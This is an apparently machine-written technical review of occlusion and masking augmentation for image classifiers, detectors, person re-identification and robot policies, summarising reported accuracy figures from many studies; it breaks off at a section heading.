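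Random Erasing leaves some images unchanged. In each of the others, it selects a rectangle of random area, proportions and position that fits within the image, and fills it with random pixel values.

Hide-and-Seek divides the image into a grid and hides each cell independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, an object that spans four cells is completely hidden in one image out of 16. Krishna Kumar Singh and Yong Jae Lee designed the method to locate objects with networks that learn only from image labels. A network that relies on a cat's face will mark only the face, and hiding the face in some training images makes it respond to the body too. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2019) reports that the method originally improved object localization but lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet.

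GridMask covers parts of each image with a grid of evenly spaced squares and shifts the grid by a random amount for each image. If the squares are as wide as the gaps between them, they hide a quarter of the image. Even spacing makes the squares less likely to cluster on the object or miss it entirely.

In *IPF-RDA*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared occlusion methods on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18's error fell from 4.72% when trained without occlusion to 4.31% with Random Erasing, 3.90% with Hide-and-Seek and 3.62% with GridMask.

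Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018) observed that ordinary dropout often does little in convolutional layers, probably because neighbouring values in a feature map are correlated. Their method, DropBlock, sets square blocks at random positions in each feature map to zero and scales up the remaining values to compensate. On a 14×14 map, a 7×7 block fits in 64 positions. Removing 10% of the 196 values takes an average of 0.4 blocks per map, so each position needs a probability of about 0.6% of being chosen. Fong and Vedaldi describe DropBlock's gains on ImageNet as modest but consistent, although it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.40% to 75.88% in their own shorter training runs.

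### Why covering often failed on ImageNet

Cutout improved accuracy on small images but not on ImageNet. After changing how they presented the training images, Fong and Vedaldi rejected one possible explanation, that Cutout prepares networks for covered objects while ImageNet's test photographs mostly show objects centred and in full view.

They cropped and flipped each batch of 256 images at random, as usual, and then duplicated it. They left one copy whole and covered parts of the other with Hide-and-Seek, so each step of gradient descent used both versions of every image. As a control, they also trained networks on two identical, uncovered copies. All networks then classified uncovered test images:

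| Network | One copy | Two uncovered copies | One whole and one covered copy | Best share to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.40% | 76.40% | 77.02% | 50% |
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 74.11% | 74.95% | 75.02% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 71.75% | 72.37% | 72.41% | 40% |
| AlexNet | 56.39% | 57.34% | 57.36% | 10% |

Only ResNet-50 clearly benefited from the covers. The other networks improved almost entirely because of the second copy, and the covers added less than 0.1 percentage points. ResNet-50 did slightly better with Cutout, reaching 77.25% in a single run with six squares of 84×84 pixels.

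Fong and Vedaldi also trained ResNet-50 on one copy of each image, occluded in some batches and whole in others. Accuracy was no higher than with ordinary training, even when half of the images stayed whole. The average loss is the same whether or not the occluded and whole versions of an image share a batch. Average loss therefore cannot explain this result, although it explains how hiding features changes a simple classifier. The cause is presumably the randomness of individual training steps, but Fong and Vedaldi left the question open.

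Another of their experiments suggests that the covers contributed little. They cropped and flipped each copy separately, a technique called batch augmentation. With four uncovered copies per batch, ResNet-50 reached 77.71%. Covering about half the copies raised this only to 77.82%, and covering all four gave 77.75%. Most of the improvement over 76.40% therefore came from putting several views of each image in one batch. When they spread the four copies over separate batches, accuracy was 76.01%. The run with every copy covered also shows that a network can learn to classify whole photographs well without seeing any during training.

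Some networks tolerated occlusion much better than others. Fong and Vedaldi trained networks jointly on a whole copy of each 224×224 image and a copy covered by eight squares of 112×112 pixels, which hid about four-fifths of it. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.34% to 54.95%, while ResNet-50's hardly changed, from 76.40% to 76.39%. They attribute the difference to capacity. A network trained on covered images has to recognize a cat from whichever parts remain visible, so it needs detectors for many parts, and a lower-capacity network may learn each of them less well. ResNet-50 has many more layers than AlexNet but fewer weights, so capacity here does not mean the number of weights.

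### Hiding what the network relies on most

Random covers often miss the features a network relies on, so Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) targeted those features in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They had noticed that a network's heat maps highlighted whole objects early in training but only small details later. To measure this narrowing, they calculated the share of the heat map's pixels with a value above half the maximum.

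Their method, Saliency Guided Dropout, hides the most influential values inside the network:

1. Pass the image through the convolutional layers to obtain the feature maps z.
2. Multiply each value in z by the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that value, and replace negative products with zero.
3. Set to zero the 1% of values in z that have the largest products.
4. Calculate the loss from the remaining values and update the weights.

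For step 2, Bertoin and colleagues used a running average of the network's recent weights, which made training more stable. In VGG16, the method hides about 250 of 25,000 values, or about 1%, while ordinary dropout typically removes 20% to 70%.

| Network and images | No dropout | Ordinary dropout | Saliency Guided Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 67.2% | 68.7% | 81.0% |
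| VGG16, RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images) | 59.3% | 68.1% | 84.6% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 63.6% | 64.6% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50, RESISC45 | 78.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.2% | 74.0% | 73.9% |

On ImageNet, the method also widened VGG16's focus from 1% of the heat map to 14%, compared with 2% for ordinary dropout. This is weak evidence that the network relied on more features, because the method suppresses the same kind of values that heat maps display. The accuracy gains are more convincing, but the largest came from VGG16 on small datasets with almost no other data augmentation, and ResNet-50 gained nothing on ImageNet. In a preliminary test, a vision transformer's focus was less narrow even without the method.

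Hiding too many values stopped VGG16 from learning. When Bertoin and colleagues hid 5% of the values instead of 1%, VGG16's accuracy on Imagenette fell to 9.75%, no better than guessing among ten classes. ResNet-50 still reached 76.4% with 10% hidden.

Fong and Vedaldi also tried covering the most influential region with one 56×56 square per image. VGG16 with batch normalization reached 75.06% accuracy, about the same as with half of the image hidden at random. But training on two uncovered copies of each image gave 74.95%, so neither kind of cover had much effect. For ResNet-50, the best result with a targeted square was 76.57%, compared with 76.72% for a random square of the same size.

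### Covering unimportant regions instead

Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, compared random and targeted covers directly. They first trained a ResNet-18 without covers and used its heat maps to rank all possible squares in each training image. They then trained new networks on each original image plus four or eight covered copies. The squares came from random positions, from the 10% of positions with the lowest average importance, or from the 10% with the highest. With four copies, accuracy on uncovered CIFAR-100 images was as follows:

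| Share covered | Random square | Unimportant square | Important square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 58.9% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 54.1% |
| 30% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 47.3% |

Accuracy was 62.7% without covers. Covering important squares lowered it at every size, while covering small unimportant squares raised it slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that covering the decisive region makes the label inconsistent with the image, since a picture labelled "fox" may no longer show a fox.

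In the main experiment, classifiers sorted malware into 17 families using images that showed each program's bytes as grey pixels. Every kind of cover reduced validation accuracy, averaged over three runs, from 72.8% without covers to at best 71.6% with random squares, 71.4% with squares over unimportant areas and 70.7% with squares over important ones. A square hides stretches of the program's code or data, which may contain the structure that identifies the family.

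These results seem to contradict those for Saliency Guided Dropout, but the methods differ in important ways. Ebrahimi and colleagues covered 5% to 30% of the image, whereas Bertoin and colleagues hid 1% of the internal values. Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the first network's heat maps to place each square, then kept it there throughout training. Saliency Guided Dropout recalculates its mask as the network learns, so it can hide a different feature when the network starts to rely on it.

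Yang and colleagues went further in the opposite direction and protected informative regions. For each image, they searched for pixels where a tiny change would alter the classification, and gave more importance to pixels that needed a smaller change. Their version of Cutout may erase only squares whose total importance is at or below the 60th percentile for squares of that size. For Hide-and-Seek and GridMask, they first cover the image as usual and then restore one important square. A ResNet-50 made these errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.34% without covers:

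| Method | Ordinary version | Protected version |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 4.19% | 3.27% |
| Random Erasing | 4.18% | 3.33% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 4.40% | 3.28% |
| GridMask | 3.85% | 3.45% |

Protecting features from occlusion clearly improved accuracy on ordinary images here, although the figure for ordinary Cutout came from an earlier publication. This does not show that protection reduces over-reliance. If the network relies mainly on the bird, protecting it avoids training images in which nothing visible supports the label, but if the network relies mainly on the water behind the bird, protection preserves that shortcut.

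Covering the decisive region can instead teach the network to use a shortcut. If that region is the background, the network has to rely more on the bird, but if it is the bird, the network learns to predict "waterbird" from the water alone. Testing on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish these cases, because the background in those photographs still predicts the label. Smaller covers, or covers that leave part of the object visible, are less likely to remove the evidence for the label, but they also leave more of a shortcut visible.

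### Objects that something else blocks

Occlusion training has a more direct purpose when test photographs contain blocked objects. To measure how well networks handle real obstructions, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) cut 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object from videos for *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. They sorted the images by whether the object was fully visible, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. They further trained networks pretrained on ImageNet, using unobstructed images only.

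The best network was a Swin transformer trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. On a subset of 552 images, it recognized 94.0% of unobstructed objects, 83.7% of those up to half hidden and 77.2% of those more than half hidden. People scored 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0%. Across the full benchmark, all networks lost accuracy at roughly the same rate as more of the object was hidden, so their ranking on unobstructed objects largely predicted their ranking on partly hidden ones. A high score on partly hidden objects may therefore reflect a better classifier overall rather than an ability to cope with missing parts.

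Kassaw and colleagues also added artificial covers to unobstructed images and found that networks ranked similarly on these and on real obstructions. They concluded that artificial covers are a reasonable substitute when comparing networks. However, a gain on artificial covers may not carry over to real obstructions. They trained a ResNeXt-50 with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. When zebra-striped boxes hid more than half of the object, CutMix raised accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4%. When real obstructions hid more than half, accuracy fell slightly, from 49.6% to 48.0%.

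The shape of an obstruction matters as well as its area. Swin nearly matched people when solid boxes hid most of an object, but fell further behind when fence-like grids or slanted lines hid the same amount. It also did worse on patterns made of squares up to four pixels wide than on coarser ones. Swin divides images into patches of 4×4 pixels, so a fine pattern affects almost every patch, while larger obstructions leave some intact.

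Transformers vary in how well they handle occlusion. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on both images and language outperformed people on heavily occluded photographs, while the accuracy of most models trained on images alone dropped steeply.

An obstruction both removes information from an image and adds a distracting pattern. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) separated these effects by covering photographs of 196 types of car with either plain grey or cut-outs of leaves, smoke and rubble. Leaves and rubble reduced the accuracy of a network trained on uncovered photographs much more than grey covers of the same extent did. Heat maps suggested that the network's attention shifted to the leaves or rubble.

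OASIC removes the distracting pattern before classifying the image. It compares each part of the image with unobstructed reference photographs of cars and paints the parts that look unusual grey. It also estimates how much of the image is covered and uses that estimate to choose one of several networks to classify it. Gijzen and colleagues trained each network with random grey covers up to a different maximum share of the image. Each network did best when the test image was covered to about its own maximum, so no single amount of training occlusion was best for every image.

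Averaged over all levels of covering, OASIC was 23.7 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on uncovered images and 18.5 points more accurate than one trained on images covered with leaves. Part of the gain comes from making test images resemble the grey-covered training images. OASIC depends on detecting the obstruction, which becomes harder as less of the car is visible.

### Natural and artificial obstructions

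Networks trained on images covered by plain shapes may not recognize objects behind natural obstructions, a problem that painting the obstructions grey avoids. Coggan and Tong (2024) studied this problem in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects* by training four copies of one convolutional network on ImageNet. One copy was trained on ordinary images, and the others on images covered by plain geometric shapes, plain shapes with the outlines of real objects, or real objects with their textures.

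All three kinds of occlusion training improved accuracy on covered test images. But only the natural outlines made the network's pattern of successes and failures across covers more like that of 30 people, and natural textures increased the similarity further. Coggan and Tong warned that the differences in accuracy might simply reflect how closely each network's training covers resembled the test covers.

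Their later study, *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* (2026), included transformers as well as convolutional networks. Networks trained on images partly covered by geometric shapes remained vulnerable to natural obstructions. They conclude that people learn both to recognize objects from partial views and to separate natural objects from one another. A grey square gives a network little practice at separating objects, because it contains no features that could belong to another object.

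Occlusion training may also change how a network combines features more than which features it detects. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports that networks trained with and without occluded images differed most in their higher layers. Retraining only those layers might therefore be enough, as retraining the last layer often was for the bird photographs.

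### Implications for new lighting and scenes

Higher accuracy on occluded images shows that a network can classify images when some local features are missing. It is weaker evidence that the network can handle dim light, which affects the whole image, or a new background, which may be associated with the wrong class.

When objects are partly blocked, a network that over-relies on the background can score better than one that relies on the object. If reeds hide most of a duck, the first network can still use the water, but the second can see little of the duck's shape. To remove this advantage, an experimenter would have to change the surroundings as well as cover the object.

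Training networks on one kind of image damage sometimes helps them with other kinds, and sometimes does not. *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision* (2021) describes a study in which training with visual noise also helped networks recognize objects in natural weather conditions. It contrasts this with work by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks trained on one distortion failed on another that people found very similar. Occlusion training could therefore help under new lighting or in new scenes, but accuracy on occluded images is not enough to predict whether it will.

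## Image models tested under new lighting, backgrounds and cameras

New lighting, a new background or a different camera leaves an object in full view but changes much of the rest of the image. Hiding parts of the training images has barely changed accuracy under new brightness and contrast. It has helped with new backgrounds when the developer knew where the object was, but it has repeatedly made networks worse at recognizing people in images from unfamiliar cameras.

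### Training under one light

Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, used NORB, a collection of photographs of objects in five categories under six lighting conditions. They trained small convolutional networks under one light and tested them under all six. Some networks used dropout or weight decay, and others had extra filters modelled on cells in the retina:

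| Network | Training light | Light 1 | Light 2 | Light 3 | Light 4 | Light 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 82.2% | 46.4% | 86.2% | 58.8% | 79.5% |
| Weight decay | 89.6% | 87.0% | 48.5% | 86.9% | 60.8% | 80.3% |
| Dropout | 89.2% | 86.3% | 48.5% | 86.3% | 59.9% | 81.3% |
| Retina-like filters | 93.3% | 90.9% | 56.7% | 91.2% | 61.9% | 88.2% |

The ordinary network averaged 70.6% accuracy over the five unfamiliar lights, and the network with dropout averaged 72.5%. The gains from dropout ranged from 0.1 to 4.1 percentage points, all within the reported uncertainty. Weight decay did about as well as dropout.

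Dropout helped much more against noise. When the group added moderate random noise to test images under the familiar light, accuracy was 35.5% for the ordinary network and 66.5% with dropout. This may be because noise disturbs each pixel independently, much as dropout removes each unit independently. A change of light shifts many units together, which dropout almost never does.

The retina-like filters compare the centre of a small patch with its surroundings. Their weights kᵢ sum to zero, so adding the same brightness b to every pixel leaves the response unchanged:

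Σ kᵢ(xᵢ + b) = Σ kᵢxᵢ + b Σ kᵢ = Σ kᵢxᵢ.

Average accuracy under the unfamiliar lights rose to 77.8%. The filters helped even more with handwritten digits. The group trained networks on black digits against a white background and tested them on white digits against a black background. The ordinary network recognized 29.0% of the inverted digits, and the network with the filters recognized 93.9%. Both gains come from building insensitivity to brightness into the network, without hiding anything during training.

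### Brightness, contrast and noise

*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) compares three training methods on standard sets of corrupted images: Cutout, random noise over the whole training image, and the paper's own method, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a random square. Patch Gaussian is the same as noise over the whole image when the square is very large, and it hides the square's contents, as Cutout does, when the noise is very strong.

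The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Errors on corrupted images are relative to those of the ordinary network, so values below 1 are better:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Noise | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cutout | 76.2% | 1.015 | 0.991 | 1.008 | 1.017 |
| Noise everywhere | 75.6% | 0.620 | 1.019 | 1.051 | 1.073 |
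| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 0.585 | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.978 |

Cutout changed each of these errors by less than 2%. Training with noise over the whole image greatly reduced the error on noisy images but raised it on the other three corruptions. Patch Gaussian kept the benefit against noise and slightly reduced the other errors. DropBlock, which removes blocks of hidden features instead of pixels, lowered the average error over all corruptions by 2.9%.

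On CIFAR-10, the effect of Cutout depended on the network and the size of the masked square. With 16-pixel squares, the average corruption error fell by 8.8% for one network and rose by 0.2% for another. With the square size selected by the group's tuning procedure, the second network's error rose by 26.5%. Cutout improved accuracy on ordinary images in all three cases, so those gains were a poor guide to performance on corrupted images.

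Lopes and colleagues disturbed test images at one spatial frequency at a time. Training with Cutout encouraged networks to use fine detail but left them sensitive to disturbances in it. Training with noise over the whole image made them discard fine detail, which protected them from noise but reduced their accuracy. With Patch Gaussian, the early layers still passed on fine detail, but the output was less sensitive to disturbances in it.

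### Hiding features that extend over the whole image

Covering a small part of an image leaves most of a global feature visible, even when a network learns which part to cover. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to alter images before they reached a classifier, so that the classifier would fail but little of each image would change. They tested the method on greyscale photographs of geese and pelicans, adding a mark that revealed the class. When the mark was a logo, the method raised accuracy on unmarked test images from 51.9% to 74.1%. When it was a watermark across the whole image, accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 61.0%. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier trained on unmarked images reached 78.9%. They left backgrounds and ambient lighting to future work.

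Frequency Dropout hides global features by filtering the feature maps inside a network. Islam and Glocker (2022), in *Frequency Dropout*, apply it after each convolution:

1. Choose one of three kinds of filter at random: a blur, which removes fine detail; an edge filter, which removes smooth areas; or a Gabor filter, which keeps a band of frequencies in one direction.
2. Draw the filter's settings at random for each feature map.
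3. Filter a random selection of the maps and leave the others unchanged.

Filtering weakens or removes some frequencies across the whole map, so the network cannot always rely on them. The blur preserves average brightness, so uniform lighting changes are hidden mainly by the edge filter, whose weights sum to zero like those of the retina-like filters.

For a ResNet-18, Frequency Dropout raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 70.4% to 74.4% and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 43.7% to 48.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. Each figure averages only two training runs. Islam and Glocker also tested transfer between collections of digits. In one direction, from USPS to MNIST, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% with Frequency Dropout.

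The medical test of Frequency Dropout used heart scans from two manufacturers' MRI machines. The network had to outline three regions of the heart, and the score measured how well its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. A version of Frequency Dropout that only blurs raised the average score from 66.0 to 66.5 when the network trained on manufacturer A's scans and was tested on B's, and from 44.8 to 49.4 in the other direction. In the second case, though, the score for the heart muscle fell from 42.1 to 40.5.

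Two related methods choose what to hide based on its content. Baifeng Shi and colleagues introduced Informative Dropout in 2020 to reduce reliance on texture. It is more likely to drop a hidden unit where a patch of the image resembles its neighbours, as in grass or fur, and tends to keep units at edges and outlines. Representation Self-Challenging, introduced the same year by Zeyi Huang and colleagues, suppresses the feature activations that most influence the score for the correct class, so the network has to predict from the rest. It resembles Saliency Guided Dropout but can also suppress an entire feature map, which may carry a global feature. Neither method distinguishes shortcuts from useful features.

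Style can also be varied instead of hidden. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, change the mean μ and the spread σ of each feature map:

x → γ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are random mixtures of the spreads and means from two training images. If dim light halves every value in a map, it also halves μ and σ, so (x − μ)/σ stays the same. The network therefore learns to recognize the same pattern at many levels of brightness and contrast.

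Zhou and colleagues tested MixStyle on PACS, a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy was 79.5% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 78.3% with Cutout, 79.2% with DropBlock and 83.7% with MixStyle. They argue that dropping activations makes a network learn more patterns but does not prepare it for unfamiliar styles.

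### Replacing the object or the background

When random occlusion hides the bird in a training image, the model can come to rely more on the water. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021), Chang, Adam and Goldenberg avoided this by changing the training target whenever they removed the object. Their method needs a box or outline around each object and creates two kinds of image.

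For the first kind, they removed the object, filled the gap to match the background, and trained the network to give the original class y a low probability. The loss on such an image is

−log(1 − P(y)).

If the network still gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 after the bird is removed, the loss is 2.3, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. In the second kind of image, the object and its label stayed the same, but the background was replaced with noise or its pixels were shuffled.

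They used the bird photographs and ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. The hardest ImageNet-9 test gives every object a background from the next class in the list. The table shows accuracy with the best replacement method for each dataset:

| Training | ImageNet-9, ordinary | ImageNet-9, wrong background | Birds, usual habitat | Birds, wrong habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
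| Ordinary | 82.0% | 47.5% | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Object removed | 80.5% | 50.0% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Background replaced | 83.5% | 53.3% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Both, with a penalty on using the background | 81.9% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 90.6% |

Removing the bird helped more than replacing its background, but somewhat reduced accuracy in the usual habitat. Filling the gap with a plausible background painted by a generative network raised accuracy in the wrong habitat from 76.1% to 85.6%, while filling it with random noise lowered accuracy to 73.2%. This may be because a network can learn that a patch of noise means "no bird" and still use the water in every other image.

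Chang and colleagues ran a more realistic test with photographs from wildlife cameras. They trained networks to identify 15 classes of animal and tested them at familiar and new locations. The best combination of methods removed animals from some training images and penalized use of the background. It raised the AUC from 70.2% to 74.0% at new locations and from 82.1% to 86.9% at familiar ones, so the gap between them grew from 11.9 to 12.9 points. The networks improved overall but showed no sign of depending less on familiar places.

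### Heat maps that point at the object

If over-reliance on the background makes networks less robust, networks whose heat maps concentrate on the object should be more robust. Chang and colleagues tested this by scoring how well each network's heat maps matched the object's outline and comparing those scores with the network's accuracy.

Networks' heat-map scores were only weakly related to their accuracy. A straight-line fit accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-9 with wrong backgrounds (R² = 0.4), 16% at new wildlife-camera locations and 8% for birds in the wrong habitat.

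Some networks had good heat maps and poor accuracy. The group's penalty on using the background was

λ Σⱼ (∂ŷ/∂xⱼ)² (1 − rⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 − rⱼ),

where ŷ is the network's output for the correct class, rⱼ is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the heat-map score on ImageNet-9 with wrong backgrounds was 61.2, the same as for the best combined method. Accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 55.5% for the combined method and 47.5% for ordinary training. The penalty limits the response to tiny changes in background pixels, which need not limit the response to an entirely different background. A strong penalty may also interfere with learning the object.

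A more direct test compares the same object on two backgrounds. The group measured how much more probability networks assigned to the next class when the background came from that class. Of the methods that created only one kind of image, removing objects made networks least sensitive to the background change, but replacing backgrounds gave higher accuracy. Networks trained with replaced backgrounds had apparently also learned more about the objects from the extra images of them.

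### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Real photographs often contain several shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues warn in a survey that removing the known ones can lead a network to use others, and that tests for the known shortcuts will not detect this. Li and colleagues documented such a case in 2023, and it became known as the Whac-a-Mole effect. In their test set, UrbanCars, the shortcuts are the background and an object that often appears with the car.

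Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear classifier. Each feature is right with probability ρ in training, independently of the others once the label is known. After training on unlimited data, a feature adds

s = log(ρ/(1 − ρ))

to the margin when it agrees with the label and subtracts s when it disagrees. A shortcut adds nothing if edits randomize it in every training image.

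Suppose the car itself gives the right answer in 75% of training images, the background in 90% and the accompanying object in 85%. Their contributions are then 1.1, 2.2 and 1.7. For test images in which the car is a correct guide, the margins are as follows:

| Misleading features in the test image | Nothing randomized | Accompanying object randomized | Both shortcuts randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
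| Background | 0.6, right | −1.1, wrong | 1.1, right |
| Accompanying object | 1.6, right | 3.3, right | 1.1, right |
| Both | −2.8, wrong | −1.1, wrong | 1.1, right |

Randomizing the accompanying object makes the classifier fail on images where only the background misleads. The car and the object together had outweighed the background in these images, but the car alone does not, even though the background's weight has not increased. The lowest margin in the table still rises from −2.8 to −1.1, and Alavi proves that, in this model, randomizing more shortcuts never reduces accuracy on the worst group. A developer who tests only one kind of misleading image could therefore wrongly conclude that the edits did harm overall.

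In simulations, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy. When half the training images were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Occlusion training usually leaves many images or regions uncovered, so its side effects may be weaker too. Deep networks showed the predicted pattern on synthetic and real images.

### Recognizing people through unfamiliar cameras

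Hiding parts of images has most clearly harmed person re-identification, the task of finding photographs of the same person taken by different cameras. The people in the test images are not in the training images, so the network must compare photographs instead of choosing from a list of known people. A common score, rank-1 accuracy, is the share of searches in which the first result shows the right person.

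Random Erasing is a standard method in this field. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, which introduced the method (2017), reports gains of two to three points in rank-1 accuracy on two large datasets, Market-1501 and DukeMTMC. In *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019) also trained on one dataset and tested on the other, so that all the cameras were new:

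| Trained on | Tested on | Without erasing | With erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Market-1501 | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| DukeMTMC | DukeMTMC | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Market-1501 | DukeMTMC | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| DukeMTMC | Market-1501 | 39.7% | 32.5% |

Erasing lowered accuracy even more in the final system, which added several other improvements. Without erasing, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 41.4% on DukeMTMC and from 47.4% to 54.3% on Market-1501.

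Other groups found the same reversal. Zhou and colleagues trained two networks on each of these datasets and tested them on the other. Random Erasing reduced rank-1 accuracy in all four cases, by 3.1 to 8.5 points, and DropBlock reduced it in three. *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect* (2021) also reports losses in both directions, of 11.9 and 6.6 points. The reversal is much better supported than the explanations for it.

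Luo and colleagues infer that erasing makes a network learn more about the training dataset in particular. The model in *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (2026) also did worse on new datasets when trained with random cropping and erasing. The paper attributes this to missing body parts, because the model needs small details to tell people apart and the erased rectangles often remove them.

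Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Person Re-identification via Balancing Alignment and Uniformity*, measured what happened to the representations. Their networks convert each photograph into a vector f of length 1, and uniformity measures how widely these vectors spread:

log E[exp(−2‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²)],

where E is the average over pairs of photographs. The value is zero if all the vectors are identical and becomes more negative as they spread out. As the group altered more of the training images, photographs of the same person moved closer together, but the vectors as a whole became less spread out, especially on an unfamiliar dataset. They concluded that the networks had come to depend on a few dominant features and neglected subtle ones.

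The two-feature example suggests how hiding could cause this. Suppose a jacket has a distinctive logo and colour. A rectangle often hides the whole logo but rarely all of the colour, so training shifts reliance from the logo to the colour. This helps as long as the cameras stay the same. But a camera with a different colour balance changes the jacket's colour everywhere and leaves the logo recognizable. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by measuring reliance on colour before and after training with erasing.

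The harm also depends on how training uses the altered images. Cho and colleagues combined erasing with crops, colour changes and other alterations. Average rank-1 accuracy on new datasets was 56.7% without altered images and 52.5% when the network was also trained to classify altered images by identity. It was 59.0% when training instead pulled each altered image's vector towards those of unaltered photographs of the same person, and adding losses that spread the vectors apart raised it to 65.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of erasing, but altered images can improve accuracy on new datasets with a suitable loss.

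### Editing the scene instead of covering it

Image generators can now edit training photographs to resemble the conditions in which a model will be used. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of editing with plain occlusion. They trained detectors on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage and tested them on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. They also trained one detector on images with black bars over 20% to 40% of their area, and others on images to which Qwen, a generative editing model, had added camouflage.

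The score, mean average precision, combines how well the detector locates and identifies vehicles, with 100 as the maximum:

| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With edited images | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With images from a fine-tuned editor | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

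On all camouflaged images, the original detector scored 56.8. Training with black bars raised the score to 62.6, and training with edited images raised it to 69.9. Using both also gave 69.9, so the bars helped on their own but added nothing once the training images included realistic camouflage.

Foliage and netting hide parts of a vehicle, so occlusion training suits them. Multi-spectral camouflage mainly changes the surface and leaves the shape visible. With this camouflage, the bars lowered the score by 4.2 points. Unmodified Qwen did no better, because it could not reproduce the camouflage convincingly. After Qwen was fine-tuned on 14 image pairs, its edits raised the score above the original detector's.

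Developers need to know which shift to expect before they can edit images to match it, but they can cover part of an image with a black bar without knowing this. Stein and colleagues, for example, named the kind of camouflage in their instructions to the editor. They tested only one detector, and they checked the edited images for damage such as missing or enlarged gun barrels.

Edits that damage the object are a particular risk because the edited image keeps its old label. In one of Alavi's simulations, the remaining shortcuts always agreed with the label, and a single edit among 1,000 examples reversed the object feature. The classifier could fit that example only by using the shortcuts, and once it had, its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero. Penalizing large weights made the classifier tolerate some bad edits. In tests on six image benchmarks, training with automatically generated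 edits did better than ordinary training on five, but not as well as training with exact edits.

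## Robots trained with partly covered camera images

Occlusion training has produced some of its largest gains on robots. A robot acts on its camera images many times in a row, so one bad movement can lead to a view that no demonstration contained, and then to more mistakes. A change of scene that would lower an image classifier's accuracy by a few points can therefore stop a robot from completing almost any task. This happened when Ding and colleagues moved their robot to a blue or brown tabletop. They compared 13 ways of training the same policy, so their results also give some evidence about why covering parts of the images works.

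### Predicting movements and future video

The policy is a world-action model, a network that learns to predict both a robot's movements and what its cameras will show next. Ding and colleagues used one called Fast-WAM, which starts from a pretrained video generator. It receives the current images from three cameras, a written instruction and the robot's own position. From these it predicts the next 32 steps of movement and eight future video frames. Training minimizes

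L = ℓ_act + λ ℓ_world,

where ℓ_act is the error in the movements, ℓ_world is the error in the video, and λ is 1. When the robot is working, the model skips the video and outputs only the movements.

Occlusion training changes only the current images, and only in half of the training examples. For each of these examples, a random number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the image to cover, in either one camera's view or all three. The recorded movements and future video stay the same, so the model has to predict uncovered future video from partly covered current images. The test images are all uncovered.

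### Results under new backgrounds, lighting and clutter

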